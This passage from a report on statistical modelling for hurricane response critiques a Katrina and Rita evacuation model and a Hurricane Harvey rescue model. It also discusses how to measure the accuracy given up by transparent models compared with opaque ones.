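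Earlier models of this survey's data relied heavily on what people had feared and how much official warnings had influenced them, which a county can't look up before a storm. Sun and colleagues wanted to match those models using more accessible facts. Their tables list 13 inputs: age, sex, race, marital status, home ownership, household size, education, income, how exposed the address is to hurricanes, the number of registered vehicles, and the vehicles, trailers and money needed for the evacuation.

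They set aside a tenth of the households for testing and looked for thresholds in the rest. For each numerical input, they trained a decision tree with a single split. The algorithm picks the threshold that gives the two resulting groups the lowest average Gini impurity, weighted by group size. Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is and equals 2q(1 − q), where q is the share who stayed. If 20 of 100 households stayed, the impurity is 0.32. A threshold that splits them into a group of 30, of which 15 stayed, and a group of 70, of which 5 stayed, lowers the average impurity to 0.24.

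Decision trees with two or sometimes three questions revealed effects that depend on a pair of inputs. Each pair combined one fact about the household or its location with one about its resources. The equation includes the product of the two inputs only for households in the part of the tree where the effect appeared.

Every candidate then had to pass a likelihood-ratio test, which asks whether adding it improves the fit by more than chance would. If L₀ is the log-likelihood (a measure of how well a model fits its data) without the new effect and L₁ is the value with it, the test statistic is

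−2(L₀ − L₁)

and a value above 6.63 corresponds to p below 0.01. An improvement from −500 to −495 gives 10, which passes. Four single thresholds and four pairs survived, and the final equation is

P(household leaves) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

z = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ φⱼxⱼ·I(xⱼ > aⱼ) + Σ ψₖ·(product of pair k)·I(pair k is in its region)

where I(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

The test is more lenient than it looks because it assumes the threshold was fixed in advance, but the tree had already selected the threshold that best separated the same households. The inputs also allow nine single thresholds and at least 20 pairs, so there were many chances for one to pass. Zhao and Welsch, who find cut-offs in a similar way, correct for the number of tests on each input and treat the results as screening, not confirmation. In Sun and colleagues' final equation, three of the eight effects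 no longer reach p < 0.01 when all eight are included.

### Reading two of the weights

The number of vehicles taken has a weight of 3.121 up to one vehicle, so a household that takes one has predicted odds of leaving about 23 times (e^3.121) those of an otherwise identical household that takes none. Above one vehicle, the weight drops by 4.815 to −1.694, so each additional vehicle lowers the predicted odds of leaving unless one of the paired effects offsets this.

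Evacuation cost has a weight of 0.003 per dollar up to $704.03, so an expected cost of $700 adds 2.1 to the total and multiplies the odds of leaving by about eight. Above that threshold, a second weight of −0.003 cancels the first, at least to the three decimals printed, so an expected cost of $710 adds nothing.

The numbers in the commentary differ between the two versions of the paper. The preprint discusses the weights above, while the journal article gives 3.900 for the first vehicle and 0.007 per dollar. The model did not change, and both versions print the same table for it, but the journal's commentary describes an intermediate model that has the four single thresholds and none of the pairs.

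No planner would believe that ten extra dollars make a family much less likely to leave. The sudden drop comes from the equation, which changes the weight on the whole amount once it passes $704, not just on the part above it. Zhao and Welsch avoid this in their models of numerical outcomes by using (x − c)₊, the amount by which an input x exceeds the cut-off c, or zero if it doesn't. The line then changes slope at the cut-off without jumping.

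Households do not necessarily change their minds at $704, because Zhao and Welsch's method searches for groups at unusually high risk. For the same reason, its cut-offs in medical data can lie far from any limit a doctor would use. In liver patients, it produced a cut-off of 5.94 for bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, although the normal range ends at 1.2.

The weight for sex raises a more practical problem. Being female adds 1.535, which multiplies the odds by 4.6, but the questionnaire asked for the sex of the person filling it in. The model would give a married couple very different predictions depending on which spouse responded, and a county can't know which spouse's sex to enter.

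A reader can't calculate a full prediction from the printed table either. The weight on income is printed as 0.000, but any weight up to 0.0005 could round to that. For an income of $38,000, the difference could in principle be as large as 19, more than enough to outweigh everything else, though the real effect is probably small. An analyst reproducing the model's predictions from its printed weights, as the county contract in the previous section requires, would need more decimal places.

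### Rebuilding the test results

The published scores are all fractions of small whole numbers, so we can work out the household counts behind them. The basic model's accuracy of 0.7734 is 99/128, so there were 128 test households. The final model's recall (the share of leavers it identified) is 0.9899, or 98/99, so 99 households left and 29 stayed. Its precision (the share of predicted leavers who did leave) is 0.9333, or 98/105, so it predicted that 105 households would leave and was wrong about seven of them. It correctly identified the other 22 stayers. The same arithmetic works for all four models.

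| Model | Leavers identified, of 99 | Stayers identified, of 29 | Accuracy | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic logistic regression | 99 | 0 | 0.773 | 0.500 |
| With psychological inputs | 96 | 13 | 0.852 | 0.709 |
| With single thresholds | 95 | 17 | 0.875 | 0.773 |
| With single and paired thresholds | 98 | 22 | 0.938 | 0.874 |

(The preprint prints a recall of 0.9904 for the basic model, but its other scores fit only a recall of 1.)

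The basic model predicted that everyone would leave, which is enough for an accuracy of 77 per cent. The final model is clearly better at this task, but how much better is harder to say, partly because the AUC column, despite its name, equals the average of the two hit rates in every row. For the final model, the hit rates are 98/99 (0.990) and 22/29 (0.759), which average 0.874.

This is what happens when an analyst calculates AUC from yes-or-no predictions and not from probabilities. Yes-or-no outputs produce many ties between leavers and stayers, and AUC counts each tie as half. If the model identifies a share a of the leavers and a share b of the stayers, its AUC is

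ab + ½(a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b) = (a + b)/2

The basic model's figure of 0.5 therefore means only that none of its probabilities fell below the cut-off. The model probably still ranked households somewhat better than chance, since it included their exposure to hurricanes, and a higher cut-off would have identified some of the stayers. The table makes the thresholds look more valuable than a comparison of true AUCs probably would.

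The number of stayers is also small, so the hit rate of 76 per cent (22 of 29) has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from about 58 to 88 per cent. Adding the paired effects raised the number of stayers identified from 17 to 22, but this gain may be due to chance. Even if the final model identified the same 17 stayers plus five more, a standard test for comparing two models on the same households gives p = 0.06, and any other overlap gives weaker evidence of a difference. The final model's lead over the psychological model, 22 stayers against 13, is more likely to be real.

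All of these results depend on a single random split. A tenth of the survey should contain about 22 stayers, but this test set contained 29, so another split could have given noticeably different scores. Repeating the test over 1,000 random splits, as Zhao and Welsch do for their own comparisons, would take very little computing for a model this size. The printed weights also come from a later fit on all 1,277 households, so they differ slightly from the weights that were tested.

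The county in the previous section needs the total number of departures more than it needs to identify individual stayers. Counting yes-or-no predictions gives 105 departures for the final model and 128 for the basic model, against an actual 99. It is better to add up the predicted probabilities, which for an ordinary logistic regression sum exactly to the number who left in the training data. On the test households, the basic model's probabilities would probably have totalled about 107. For this purpose, the simplest model may therefore have been nearly as good as the most elaborate one, although the comparison could come out differently for individual zones.

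### Inputs that may already contain the answer

Data leakage means training a model on information that will not be available when the prediction is needed. Zhao and Welsch avoid an obvious case when they use a bank's telephone-sales records to predict whether a customer will buy. They remove the length of each call, because nobody knows it until the call ends. A model trained on leaked information can do very well in tests, where that information is available, and then fail in use.

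Very high scores are often the first sign of leakage. On the data used to fit it, the basic evacuation model explains 11 per cent of the variation in who left, and the model with psychological inputs explains 30 per cent. The final model explains 83 per cent, which is remarkably high for human behaviour in a disaster, especially as the model has no inputs on warnings or fears.

Two of the model's strongest inputs are the number of vehicles taken and the cost of evacuating. Sun and colleagues describe both as estimates, as if households had made them beforehand, but the survey began about four months after Katrina and three months after Rita. By then, families that had left knew how many cars they had taken and what the trip had cost, while families that had stayed could only guess. The highest cost in the data, $41,150, is easier to explain as the bill for months of displacement than as an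 estimate for a few nights away, though it may just be a recording error.

The survey wording doesn't settle the matter. Huang reprints both questionnaires, and neither includes a question about the number of vehicles taken or the cost in dollars. On cost, they ask only how much concern about expenses affected the decision. The two inputs presumably come from a part of the survey that Huang did not reprint. The reprinted forms may also differ from the originals, because the Rita form asks "Did you evacuate from Hurricane Katrina?" above a list of Rita's dates. Both forms tell people who stayed to skip the questions about when they left. If the questions on vehicles and cost had a similar instruction, the stayers would have left them blank.

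Of the 1,277 households, 558 (44 per cent) had at least one answer missing. Before any modelling, an expectation-maximization algorithm filled these blanks by alternating between estimating how the variables relate to one another and replacing each blank with the value those relationships imply. Huang's tables for this step include the evacuation decision. If the algorithm used that decision, it would have filled a stayer's blanks with values typical of stayers, giving the model's inputs information about the outcome it was meant to predict. Setting aside test households afterwards would not have exposed this problem, because the algorithm had already filled their blanks in the same way.

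The thresholds suggest that blank answers may have been filled in. The threshold for household size is 2.39 people. A tree normally places a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values, so whole-number answers of two and three would give 2.5. A threshold of 2.39 suggests that the data contain fractions, which filling in blanks tends to produce.

The vehicle weights are stranger. For households of up to 13 people, when the number of vehicles is above 2.00, one of the paired effects adds 0.969 × household size × vehicles taken. The table gives the combined contribution of vehicles taken for a household of three. We follow Sun and colleagues in assuming that a value of exactly one vehicle falls below the first threshold.

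| Vehicles taken | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.1 |
| 1.4 | −2.4 |
| 2, if the threshold printed as 2.00 is two or slightly more | −3.4 |
| 2, if it is slightly less than two | +2.4 |
| 3 | +3.6 |

If two vehicles fall below the second threshold, the model makes a family of three much less likely to leave with two cars than with one or three, which is absurd. If two vehicles fall above the threshold, the predictions for one, two and three cars are all sensible, and only values between one and two lower the predicted chance of leaving. No household takes 1.4 cars, so those values could only have come from missing data that had been filled in. The thresholds for registered vehicles, 2.01 and 2.99, similarly enclose the gap between two and three, and values inside that gap contribute less to a prediction of leaving than values on either side.

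All this is an inference from published numbers, but somebody with the data could check it quickly by counting how many of the households with fractional values had stayed. If most of them had, the model has partly learned to recognise people who left a question blank, which would not help in the next hurricane. Another check would be to refit the model on complete replies only. However, Huang found that older, poorer, less educated and Black or Hispanic respondents were more likely to leave blanks, so dropping incomplete replies would make the survey less representative.

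Zhao and Welsch's method doesn't fill in missing values. A missing value triggers none of the cut-offs, which is usually safer, but the method also allows a separate flag for missing answers where the gaps help prediction. In this survey, such a flag could become one of the strongest inputs in the model just because it records who was told to skip a question.

### What a county would have to change

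The simplest protection against leakage is to record when each input becomes known. At 72 hours before landfall, a county can look up how exposed an address is, get vehicle registrations from the state, and take a neighbourhood's household size and income from the census. It can't yet know how many vehicles people will take or what they will spend. It could ask residents about their plans before the season, but then it would have to train the model on answers also collected before a season, matched with records of what those residents actually did.

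Without those two inputs, the model would probably lose much of its apparent accuracy, and location might matter more again. In the basic model, living in a less exposed area clearly reduced the chance of leaving, with a weight of −0.882 per step on a five-step scale. In the final model, the weight is −0.329 and no longer statistically significant. This should worry emergency managers, because the final model barely distinguishes a barrier island from an inland town.

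The inputs also don't include an evacuation order. The influence of official warnings was one of the strongest effects in the psychological model, but Sun and colleagues left it out of theirs, along with the fears and expectations. Their model therefore can't estimate departures with and without an order, which is the first requirement in the county's contract.

The survey covers two hurricanes, so Sun and colleagues could have run a stronger test by training the model on the 1,007 Rita households and testing it on the 270 from Katrina, though this test would still share the survey's faults. They also needed to compare their equation with an opaque model, but they tested it only against other logistic regressions. The study therefore shows that thresholds improved on a plain formula in this survey, but not whether a random forest would have done better still.

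A random forest trained on the same table would have had access to the same suspect inputs and probably would have achieved an excellent score. A SHAP chart might have ranked vehicles taken near the top and led a reader to question the timing, but the reader would have struggled to work out the gap between one car and two from the chart. With the transparent equation, a reader could work out that gap with a calculator. The equation's transparency did not keep the suspect inputs out of the model, however, and the same weights appeared in print in 2023 and again in 2024.

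## Measuring how much accuracy a transparent model gives up

A county that chooses a short formula over a random forest may lose some predictive performance. That loss is the accuracy gap: the difference in performance on unseen cases between the best opaque model and the best interpretable one, on a stated measure. If higher values of the measure M are better,

accuracy gap = M(best opaque model) − M(best interpretable model)

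The main difficulty in measuring the accuracy gap is making sure that the comparison is between the best transparent model and the best opaque one. If an analyst spends a week tuning a random forest and then runs a logistic regression once on default settings, the analyst will probably find a gap, but some of it will be due to the unequal tuning.

### Giving both kinds of model the same chance

Analysts should train both models on the same table, limited to inputs that planners will have when the decision is due. They should also put the same effort into tuning each model's settings, such as the number of trees and maximum depth in a random forest, or the penalty λ for each extra endpoint in an optimized tree. A simple rule is to try the same number of combinations of settings, say 100, for every method. The transparent model should also include the thresholds and combined inputs that a careful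 analyst would add by hand, since a tree ensemble finds these automatically.

Testing only one type of transparent model is risky. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. For numerical outcomes, the methods ranked in a fairly consistent order, with explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data) at the top. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking was not stable, and dataset characteristics, such as size or how common each outcome was, did not reliably predict which method would perform best.

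Many evacuation and rescue models predict yes-or-no outcomes, so a county has to try several transparent models rather than pick one from a published ranking. Billa and colleagues also found that methods that search for very short models take much longer to train, though this should rarely matter for a table of a few thousand households. Their comparison includes no opaque models, so it can't be used to measure the accuracy gap between transparent and opaque models.

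Tuning biases the comparison if the analyst uses the test data to choose each model's settings. The best of 100 test scores is partly luck, so it overstates that model's accuracy, and the overstatement is largest for the model whose scores vary most from one setting to the next. The analyst therefore needs separate data for choosing the settings.

### Holding out whole storms

Suppose a county has records from several hurricanes. It can measure the gap as follows.

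1. Set one storm aside.
2. Choose the settings for each model using only the other storms, by training on all but one of them, testing on that one, and repeating for each.
3. Retrain each model on all of those storms with its chosen settings, and score it on the storm set aside in step 1.
4. Repeat the whole process until every storm has been the one set aside, and record the gap for each.

Splitting the rows at random is easier, but it often makes the accuracy gap look larger than it is. In one storm, a neighbourhood 17 miles inland may have emptied because a sheriff's deputy knocked on every door. If half its households are in the training data and half in the test data, a large tree ensemble can learn that this neighbourhood leaves and score well on the test half. A formula with six weights cannot capture such a detail. The ensemble's advantage disappears if nobody knocks on doors in the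 next storm.

The accuracy measure should match the decision. For an evacuation order, a sensible measure is the error in the predicted number of departures from each zone. For rescue, if crews can search 300 census tracts on the first day, the analyst can count how many tracts in need are among each model's top 300. AUC also depends on how well each model orders the tracts at the bottom of the list, where no crew will go that day.

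In an invented example of six storms, an opaque model finds 12, 9, −4, 11, −2 and 4 more tracts in need than a transparent one. It does better in four storms and worse in two. The average gap is 5 tracts per storm. The standard deviation between storms is 6.8, which gives a standard error of 6.8/√6, or about 2.8. With only six storms, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.57 standard errors either way, from −2.1 to 12.1.

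The results are compatible with no gap and also with 12 missed tracts in every storm, so reporting them as "no significant difference" would be misleading. The analyst should give the county the whole interval, calculated by treating each storm as one observation, however many tracts it flooded.

### Rudin's denial of a general trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a well-known graph showing accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises is not based on data and has no units on its axes. The graph comes from a call for research proposals by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and illustrates many people's assumption that more readable models are always less accurate.

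Rudin calls it a "myth" that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though people sometimes read the claim more broadly. When the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, as in a table listing each household's distance from the coast and number of cars, complex classifiers and much simpler ones often perform about equally well once an analyst has prepared the data properly. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large lead on images, so this finding does not extend to aerial photographs.

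Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The longer list can also do harm because it leaves more room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99^130, or 73 per cent. The error rate would probably be higher for a duty officer entering data during a storm.

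The other example, which is closer to emergency planning, is Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Much larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data or false assumptions about it, and preparing the data again. By the end, the most accurate models were short ones with meaningful inputs.

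This is a good objection to most measurements of the gap, including the procedure above, because they compare models on a fixed dataset. In the Katrina and Rita survey, the weights on vehicles taken raised doubts about when households answered and how missing answers were filled in. Fixing those problems could easily change the scores more than replacing the equation with a random forest would.

Rudin, who has worked in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, says she has never found an application that required an opaque model. Her experience is some evidence, but people in those fields mostly keep structured records, and a specialist in interpretable models will work harder to find a good one than a county analyst with other duties. Her claim is a reason to expect a small gap in accuracy when the inputs are meaningful, though the county still has to measure that gap.

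### Why a simple model often comes close

Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr have offered a theory of why the gap is often small. It concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a class of models F whose best member is f*, the Rashomon set is

R(θ) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + θ }

where θ is a small margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model gets 20 per cent of households wrong and θ is one percentage point, every model in the class that gets 21 per cent or fewer wrong is in the set.

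When many different models predict about equally well, it is more likely that at least one of them is simple. Searching for that model can take a lot of computing, so Semenova and colleagues suggest first trying several quite different methods on the same data, which takes little computing. If the methods reach similar scores, the search is probably worthwhile.

Their later work argues that noise makes the set larger. Some of this follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model would get a share e of households wrong if people always followed a regular pattern, but chance reverses a share r of the outcomes, whatever the inputs. One family leaves because a cousin phones, and another stays because the dog has run off. The model is now wrong when it misreads the pattern and chance does not intervene, or when it reads the pattern correctly and chance does. Its observed error is

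e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + (1 − 2r)e

so noise shrinks the difference between any two models by a factor of 1 − 2r. Take an opaque model with an error of 5 per cent on the regular pattern and a simple one with 15 per cent. If r is 0.3, their observed errors are 32 and 36 per cent, and the gap has fallen from ten points to four. If r is 0.4, it is two.

Noisy data also make a flexible model more likely to overfit, so an analyst who tunes properly will tend to choose a simpler model anyway. Evacuation surveys are noisy and small, so by this argument they are good candidates for a short formula.

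The argument makes it likely, but not certain, that some simple model is nearly as accurate as the best one. A large set of near-best models may still contain none that a person could read. Models in the set can also disagree about many individual households. Two models that are each right about 800 of 1,000 households could disagree about as many as 400 if they are wrong about different ones. Models that were about equally accurate on past storms may also differ in accuracy on the next one.

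The true accuracy gap also depends on the source of the noise. If chance reverses some people's decisions, no model can predict those reversals, and the small measured gap is the true one. If the reversals are recording errors, the simple model in the example is still ten points worse at predicting what people actually did, but scoring the models against incorrect labels hides most of that difference.

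### Tracing the price of each simplification

A county can choose a model whose complexity falls between that of a short formula and a huge ensemble. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who introduced the phrase "the price of interpretability", describe a model as a series of steps that a person can follow, such as adding one input or one split. An analyst can then find the best accuracy available at each level of complexity and see how much each simplification reduces accuracy.

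The optimized tree in the previous section got 13 per cent of households wrong with three endpoints and 12 per cent with four. Suppose that the best tree with eight endpoints gets 11 per cent wrong, the best with 30 gets 10.8 per cent, and a random forest gets 10.5 per cent. The error rate is then 2.5 percentage points higher with three endpoints than with the forest, and half a point higher with eight. Most officials could read a tree with eight endpoints on one page, so the county would have little reason to use the forest and not much more reason to insist on three endpoints. If the error rate instead fell steadily as trees grew, and the forest got only 4 per cent wrong, the county would have to choose between a tree that officials could read and much more accurate predictions.

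A single comparison between two models doesn't show this. It also lets an analyst who favors one kind of model skew the result by choosing a transparent model too short to predict well or an opaque model that is badly tuned.

### Comparisons on other data

The best broad comparisons between transparent and opaque models come from outside emergency planning. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Kruschel and colleagues that compared seven kinds of GAM with five opaque models, including random forests and XGBoost, on 20 datasets and found the GAMs' accuracy competitive. Dimitriadis and colleagues then ran a GAM of their own on 300 datasets from a standard collection. Ranked with the roughly 30 other methods in the collection, it came 11th for numerical outcomes and 7th for both yes-or-no and multi-category outcomes.

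However, their model is only partly readable because it includes a map for every pair of inputs, which would mean 78 maps for the Katrina and Rita survey. A version with only single-input curves was less accurate in their trials, so some of the model's accuracy came from the maps, which a reviewer would find hardest to check.

The more interesting result for planners concerns distribution shift. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut a connected region out of a dataset, trained on everything outside it and tested on the cases inside. An algorithm searched for the regions that were hardest to predict from the rest. On 22 datasets they compared their GAM with LightGBM, a strong tree ensemble, using R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model explains. (R² is negative when a model does worse than predicting the average every time.)

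On the missing regions, R² fell by an average of about 0.30 for the GAM and 0.55 for LightGBM, a difference of 0.247 (95 per cent interval 0.048 to 0.488). It fell less for the GAM on 18 of the 22 datasets. The average overstates the GAM's typical advantage, because two datasets, one on laptop prices and one called "treasury", account for more than 60 per cent of the total difference. The median difference is about 0.12.

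A likely reason is that a GAM's curves continue smoothly across a gap in the data, while a tree ensemble predicts in steps and has no step for cases missing from its training data. This smoothness could help a county whose records include weak and very strong hurricanes but few in between. It may not help with a storm surge higher than any on record, because Dimitriadis and colleagues cut their regions from the interior of the data. They also chose cases in which the relationship between inputs and outcome stayed the same. That relationship changed between Rita and Ike, so a smooth curve fitted to Rita would still have been wrong for Ike.

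None of the 22 datasets involves an emergency. They cover subjects such as house prices, concrete strength and aerofoil noise. The results on these datasets and the work of Kruschel and colleagues suggest that a good GAM will lose little accuracy on ordinary tabular data, and may lose less, or even gain some, when conditions shift moderately.

The supposed trade-off also depends on people understanding interpretable models better than opaque ones. In 2022, Andrew Bell and colleagues tested this in two public-policy settings by checking whether people could anticipate a model's output or pick out its most important input. They found that people could understand opaque models about as well as interpretable ones in some cases, partly because extra information about a model confused them. A county that accepts a small loss of accuracy for an interpretable model should check that its own staff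 understand it.

### The Hurricane Harvey rescue model

Leavitt's rescue model shows how hard it can be, in a real study, to find how much accuracy a transparent model gives up. The data cover 1,165 census tracts. In 513 of them, at least one person asked for help during Hurricane Harvey from the Cajun Navy, a volunteer rescue group with its own boats. Leavitt tried twelve kinds of model, including logistic regression, and scored them by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the tracts into ten groups and tests each model on each group after training it on the other nine.

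The random forest did best, with an accuracy of 62.7 per cent and an AUC of 0.671 before tuning, and 65.2 per cent and 0.695 after. Always predicting no request would be right for 652 of the 1,165 tracts, or 56 per cent (Leavitt gives 55 per cent). Leavitt reasonably objects that this would mean not searching at all, and prefers to compare the forest with searching everywhere, which is right for 44 per cent of tracts.

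Leavitt kept the logistic regression for the tuning stage, where its accuracy rose notably, but then chose the forest for its high accuracy, stable results, low rate of missed tracts and top AUC. The text doesn't give the logistic regression's scores, which a planner would most want to know, so the gap in accuracy could be half a point or six. Tuning alone gained the forest 2.5 points, so comparing a tuned model with an untuned one could easily produce a gap of that size.

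Even with both scores, 1,165 tracts would be too few to settle whether a small difference was real. Suppose the forest were right and the logistic regression wrong in 100 tracts, and the reverse were true in 75. The gap in accuracy would be 25/1,165, or 2.1 percentage points. Its standard error would be roughly the square root of the number of disagreements, divided by the number of tracts, which is (√175)/1,165, or 1.1 points. The 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.1 to 4.4 points, which includes zero. The calculation also assumes that tracts are independent, but neighbouring tracts flood together.

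A more urgent problem is that Leavitt labels the published error rates inconsistently. Leavitt reports that tuning reduced the "Type I" error rate from 0.285 to 0.231 while the "Type II" rate stayed steady. In the methods chapter, a Type II error is a miss, which is the usual meaning, but the discussion swaps the terms and calls misses Type I errors. We can use the overall accuracy and the tract counts to work out what each meaning would imply.

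| Meaning of the 0.231 | Tracts with requests missed, of 513 | Tracts without requests flagged, of 652 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tracts with requests that the model missed | about 119 | about 287 |
| Share of tracts without requests that the model flagged | about 255 | about 151 |

Depending on what "Type I error" means here, the model misses either fewer than a quarter of the tracts that asked for help or half of them. The meaning in the top row fits the improvement slightly better, because the 5.4-point fall in Type I errors would then account for 2.4 of the 2.5 points of extra accuracy, compared with 3.0 points under the other meaning. But averages over ten groups are too rough to decide between them, and a rescue coordinator would need to know which is correct before using the model.

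### Tract size and missing flood data

The label is 1 if a tract produced any request, so larger tracts are more likely to get a 1 even if their residents are in no more danger. If each household has a 1 in 2,000 chance of sending a request, a tract with 1,000 households has a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one, and a tract with 3,000 has a 78 per cent chance. Many of Leavitt's inputs are counts, such as people below the poverty line or single-parent households, and these also rise with the size of the tract. The forest's predictions rise sharply once a tract has more than 200 single-parent households, which may mean that single parents need more help or only that the tract is large.

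Ranking the tracts by population alone would be a simple check. If that ranking came close to an AUC of 0.695, the forest would have learned little about vulnerability, and the accuracy gap between it and a very transparent model would be tiny. Predicting requests per thousand residents, rather than using raw counts, would be even better.

The inputs the thesis lists are also all social and economic, and none shows where it flooded. Feng, Shao and Lin, in *Social-Geographical Patterns of Rescue Requests During Hurricane Harvey*, studied 7,453 requests posted through a Red Cross website and found that the two strongest factors were the share of homes that flooded and how much traffic had slowed. The official flood zones had no significant effect, probably because Harvey's rain flooded so many places outside them. Their model was a logistic regression, so a planner can examine each factor directly,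 but they did not use it to predict requests in unseen areas.

If flooding and traffic matter this much, adding a rough early estimate of either could improve the Harvey model more than any change of algorithm. The published version may already include such an estimate. NC State News' *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts* (2026) describes a model that also uses National Flood Insurance Program data to identify areas at risk of flooding, so its scores may differ from those in the thesis.

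All the training and test tracts in the thesis come from one hurricane. Leavitt also applied the model to a hypothetical hurricane on the coast around Wilmington, North Carolina, and presents this as evidence that it works in other regions, but there were no rescues to compare with the map. Testing the model elsewhere would require another flood with recorded rescue requests.

### Requests for rescue and need for rescue

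A perfect score on these data would mean only that the model could predict who asks for help. *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (2021) notes that during Harvey there was no official way to request rescue on social media, and volunteers searched and read posts by hand. Someone who had no internet connection, or had never heard of the Cajun Navy, might not appear in the data. Leavitt acknowledges that the requests probably don't represent everyone in need.

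Leavitt's label also leaves out the size of each emergency, so a tract with one stranded couple gets the same label as a tract with fifty stranded families. The 7,453 requests that Feng and colleagues analysed represented 40,280 people, an average of more than five per request.

Unrecorded need affects the accuracy gap in a way that depends on who goes unrecorded. Suppose first that silence is random, and that a share π of the tracts with no requests did in fact need rescue. When the test compares a tract with a request to one of these, both needed help, so on average the model ranks them correctly only half the time. The measured AUC is then

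(1 − π) × true AUC + π × 0.5

With π at 0.2, a measured AUC of 0.695 would correspond to a true AUC of about 0.74. The measured difference in AUC between two models would also be only 80 per cent of the true difference.

People who need help but don't request it are unlikely to be spread randomly. In their discussion, Feng and colleagues report fewer requests from areas where more people speak limited English, and suggest that language made it harder to ask. Their abstract reports more requests from these areas, so the direction is uncertain. If the discussion is right, a model trained on requests will give these areas a lower priority for boats, and will still score well because the same requests are missing from the test data. A more flexible model may learn such patterns more completely, and part of its advantage in measured accuracy would then come from underestimating need in these areas.

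A county can check some of this after a flood. Crews could record every address where they found someone in need, including people who had not asked for help, and a survey could cover a random sample of quiet tracts. Even 50 tracts would give a rough value for π. Without these data, a county comparing two rescue models is measuring which one better predicts website or app use.

### Weighing the gap against a hidden fault

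A county that has measured a gap still has to decide whether transparency is worth it. The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose that an opaque rescue model avoids 5 misses per event compared with a transparent one, which was the average over the six imaginary storms. Suppose also that there is a probability p that the training data contain a serious fault, such as silence among older residents. Reviewers would see the fault in the transparent model and correct it, but nobody would find it in the opaque one, where it would add 40 misses per event. The two models are equally good on average when

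40p = 5, so p = 0.125

The opaque model saves more people if the chance of such a fault is below 12.5 per cent, and the transparent model saves more if it is higher. This break-even point is uncertain because the gap is uncertain. At the top of the interval, 12.1 misses per event, it would be 30 per cent, and at the bottom the opaque model would have no advantage to offset the risk of a fault.

The calculation assumes that reviewers always notice the fault, which favours the transparent model. If they notice it only half the time, readability prevents an average of 20 misses when there is a fault, instead of 40, and the break-even point doubles to 25 per cent. If reviewers would have found half of the faults they notice anyway, by probing the opaque model, it doubles again to 50 per cent.

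The break-even point also depends on how soon the county can correct a fault. In the earlier case where reviewers always notice the fault, suppose the first storm reveals it in the opaque model and the county then corrects it. Over four storms, the opaque model would avoid 20 misses but risk 40 only once, so the break-even point is again 50 per cent. Storms don't reveal faults in the label this way, because the older residents who sent no requests in one flood will probably send none in the next.

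Nobody can look up p for a particular dataset. The pneumonia records had a serious fault, and the Katrina and Rita survey probably has one, but these cases can't show how common such faults are, because people write about datasets that have something wrong with them. A county can reduce its uncertainty with little extra work by fitting a transparent model to the same table and having local emergency managers review it before deploying the opaque one. If they find a fault, the county can correct the data for both models. If they find nothing, the case for the opaque model is stronger, although that model may have learned a fault that the transparent model's short formula had no term for, such as giving older people low priority only when they live in flats.

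## Using an opaque model where nothing simpler predicts as well

A county can fit a transparent model to a household survey because the people who review it already understand what each column means. But opaque models often predict much better than models a person could read when the inputs are weather data, river records, aerial photographs or traffic counts. A planner who uses an opaque model has to rely on testing it and on limiting what it is used to decide.

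### Inputs that mean little on their own

A small drone photograph of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. No planner could choose a weight for the redness of one pixel, because that pixel may show floodwater in one photograph and a tiled roof in the next. If the drone drifts a few feet, nearly every number changes even though the street is just as flooded. A useful model has to learn from examples how to combine pixels into edges, edges into textures, and textures into things such as water and cars. An analyst could then write a short formula that includes the amount of water in view, but the calculation of that amount would still be opaque.

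Similarly, the air pressure at one point over the Atlantic is of little use for predicting a hurricane's path without the pressures and winds around it. A river's level after heavy rain depends on how wet the ground already was, which depends on weeks of earlier weather. Traffic on one road depends on what happened upstream an hour earlier.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center used AI models in its live forecasts for the first time. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares one of them, a neural-network system from Google DeepMind, with older methods. The table gives the average distance in nautical miles between a storm's predicted and actual positions.

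| Forecast | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Official forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| European physics-based model | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| US physics-based model | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
| Simple statistical model (CLIPER5) | 293.5 | 428.8 | 230.9 | 403.7 |
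| Number of forecasts | 103 | 59 | 87 | 49 |

Of the models in the table, CLIPER5 comes closest to being transparent. It predicts a storm's path from facts such as the storm's current motion and from the paths of earlier storms. For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, its average error was 227 nautical miles larger than DeepMind's, a difference of more than half the length of the Texas coast. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CLIPER5 uses no information about the surrounding atmosphere.

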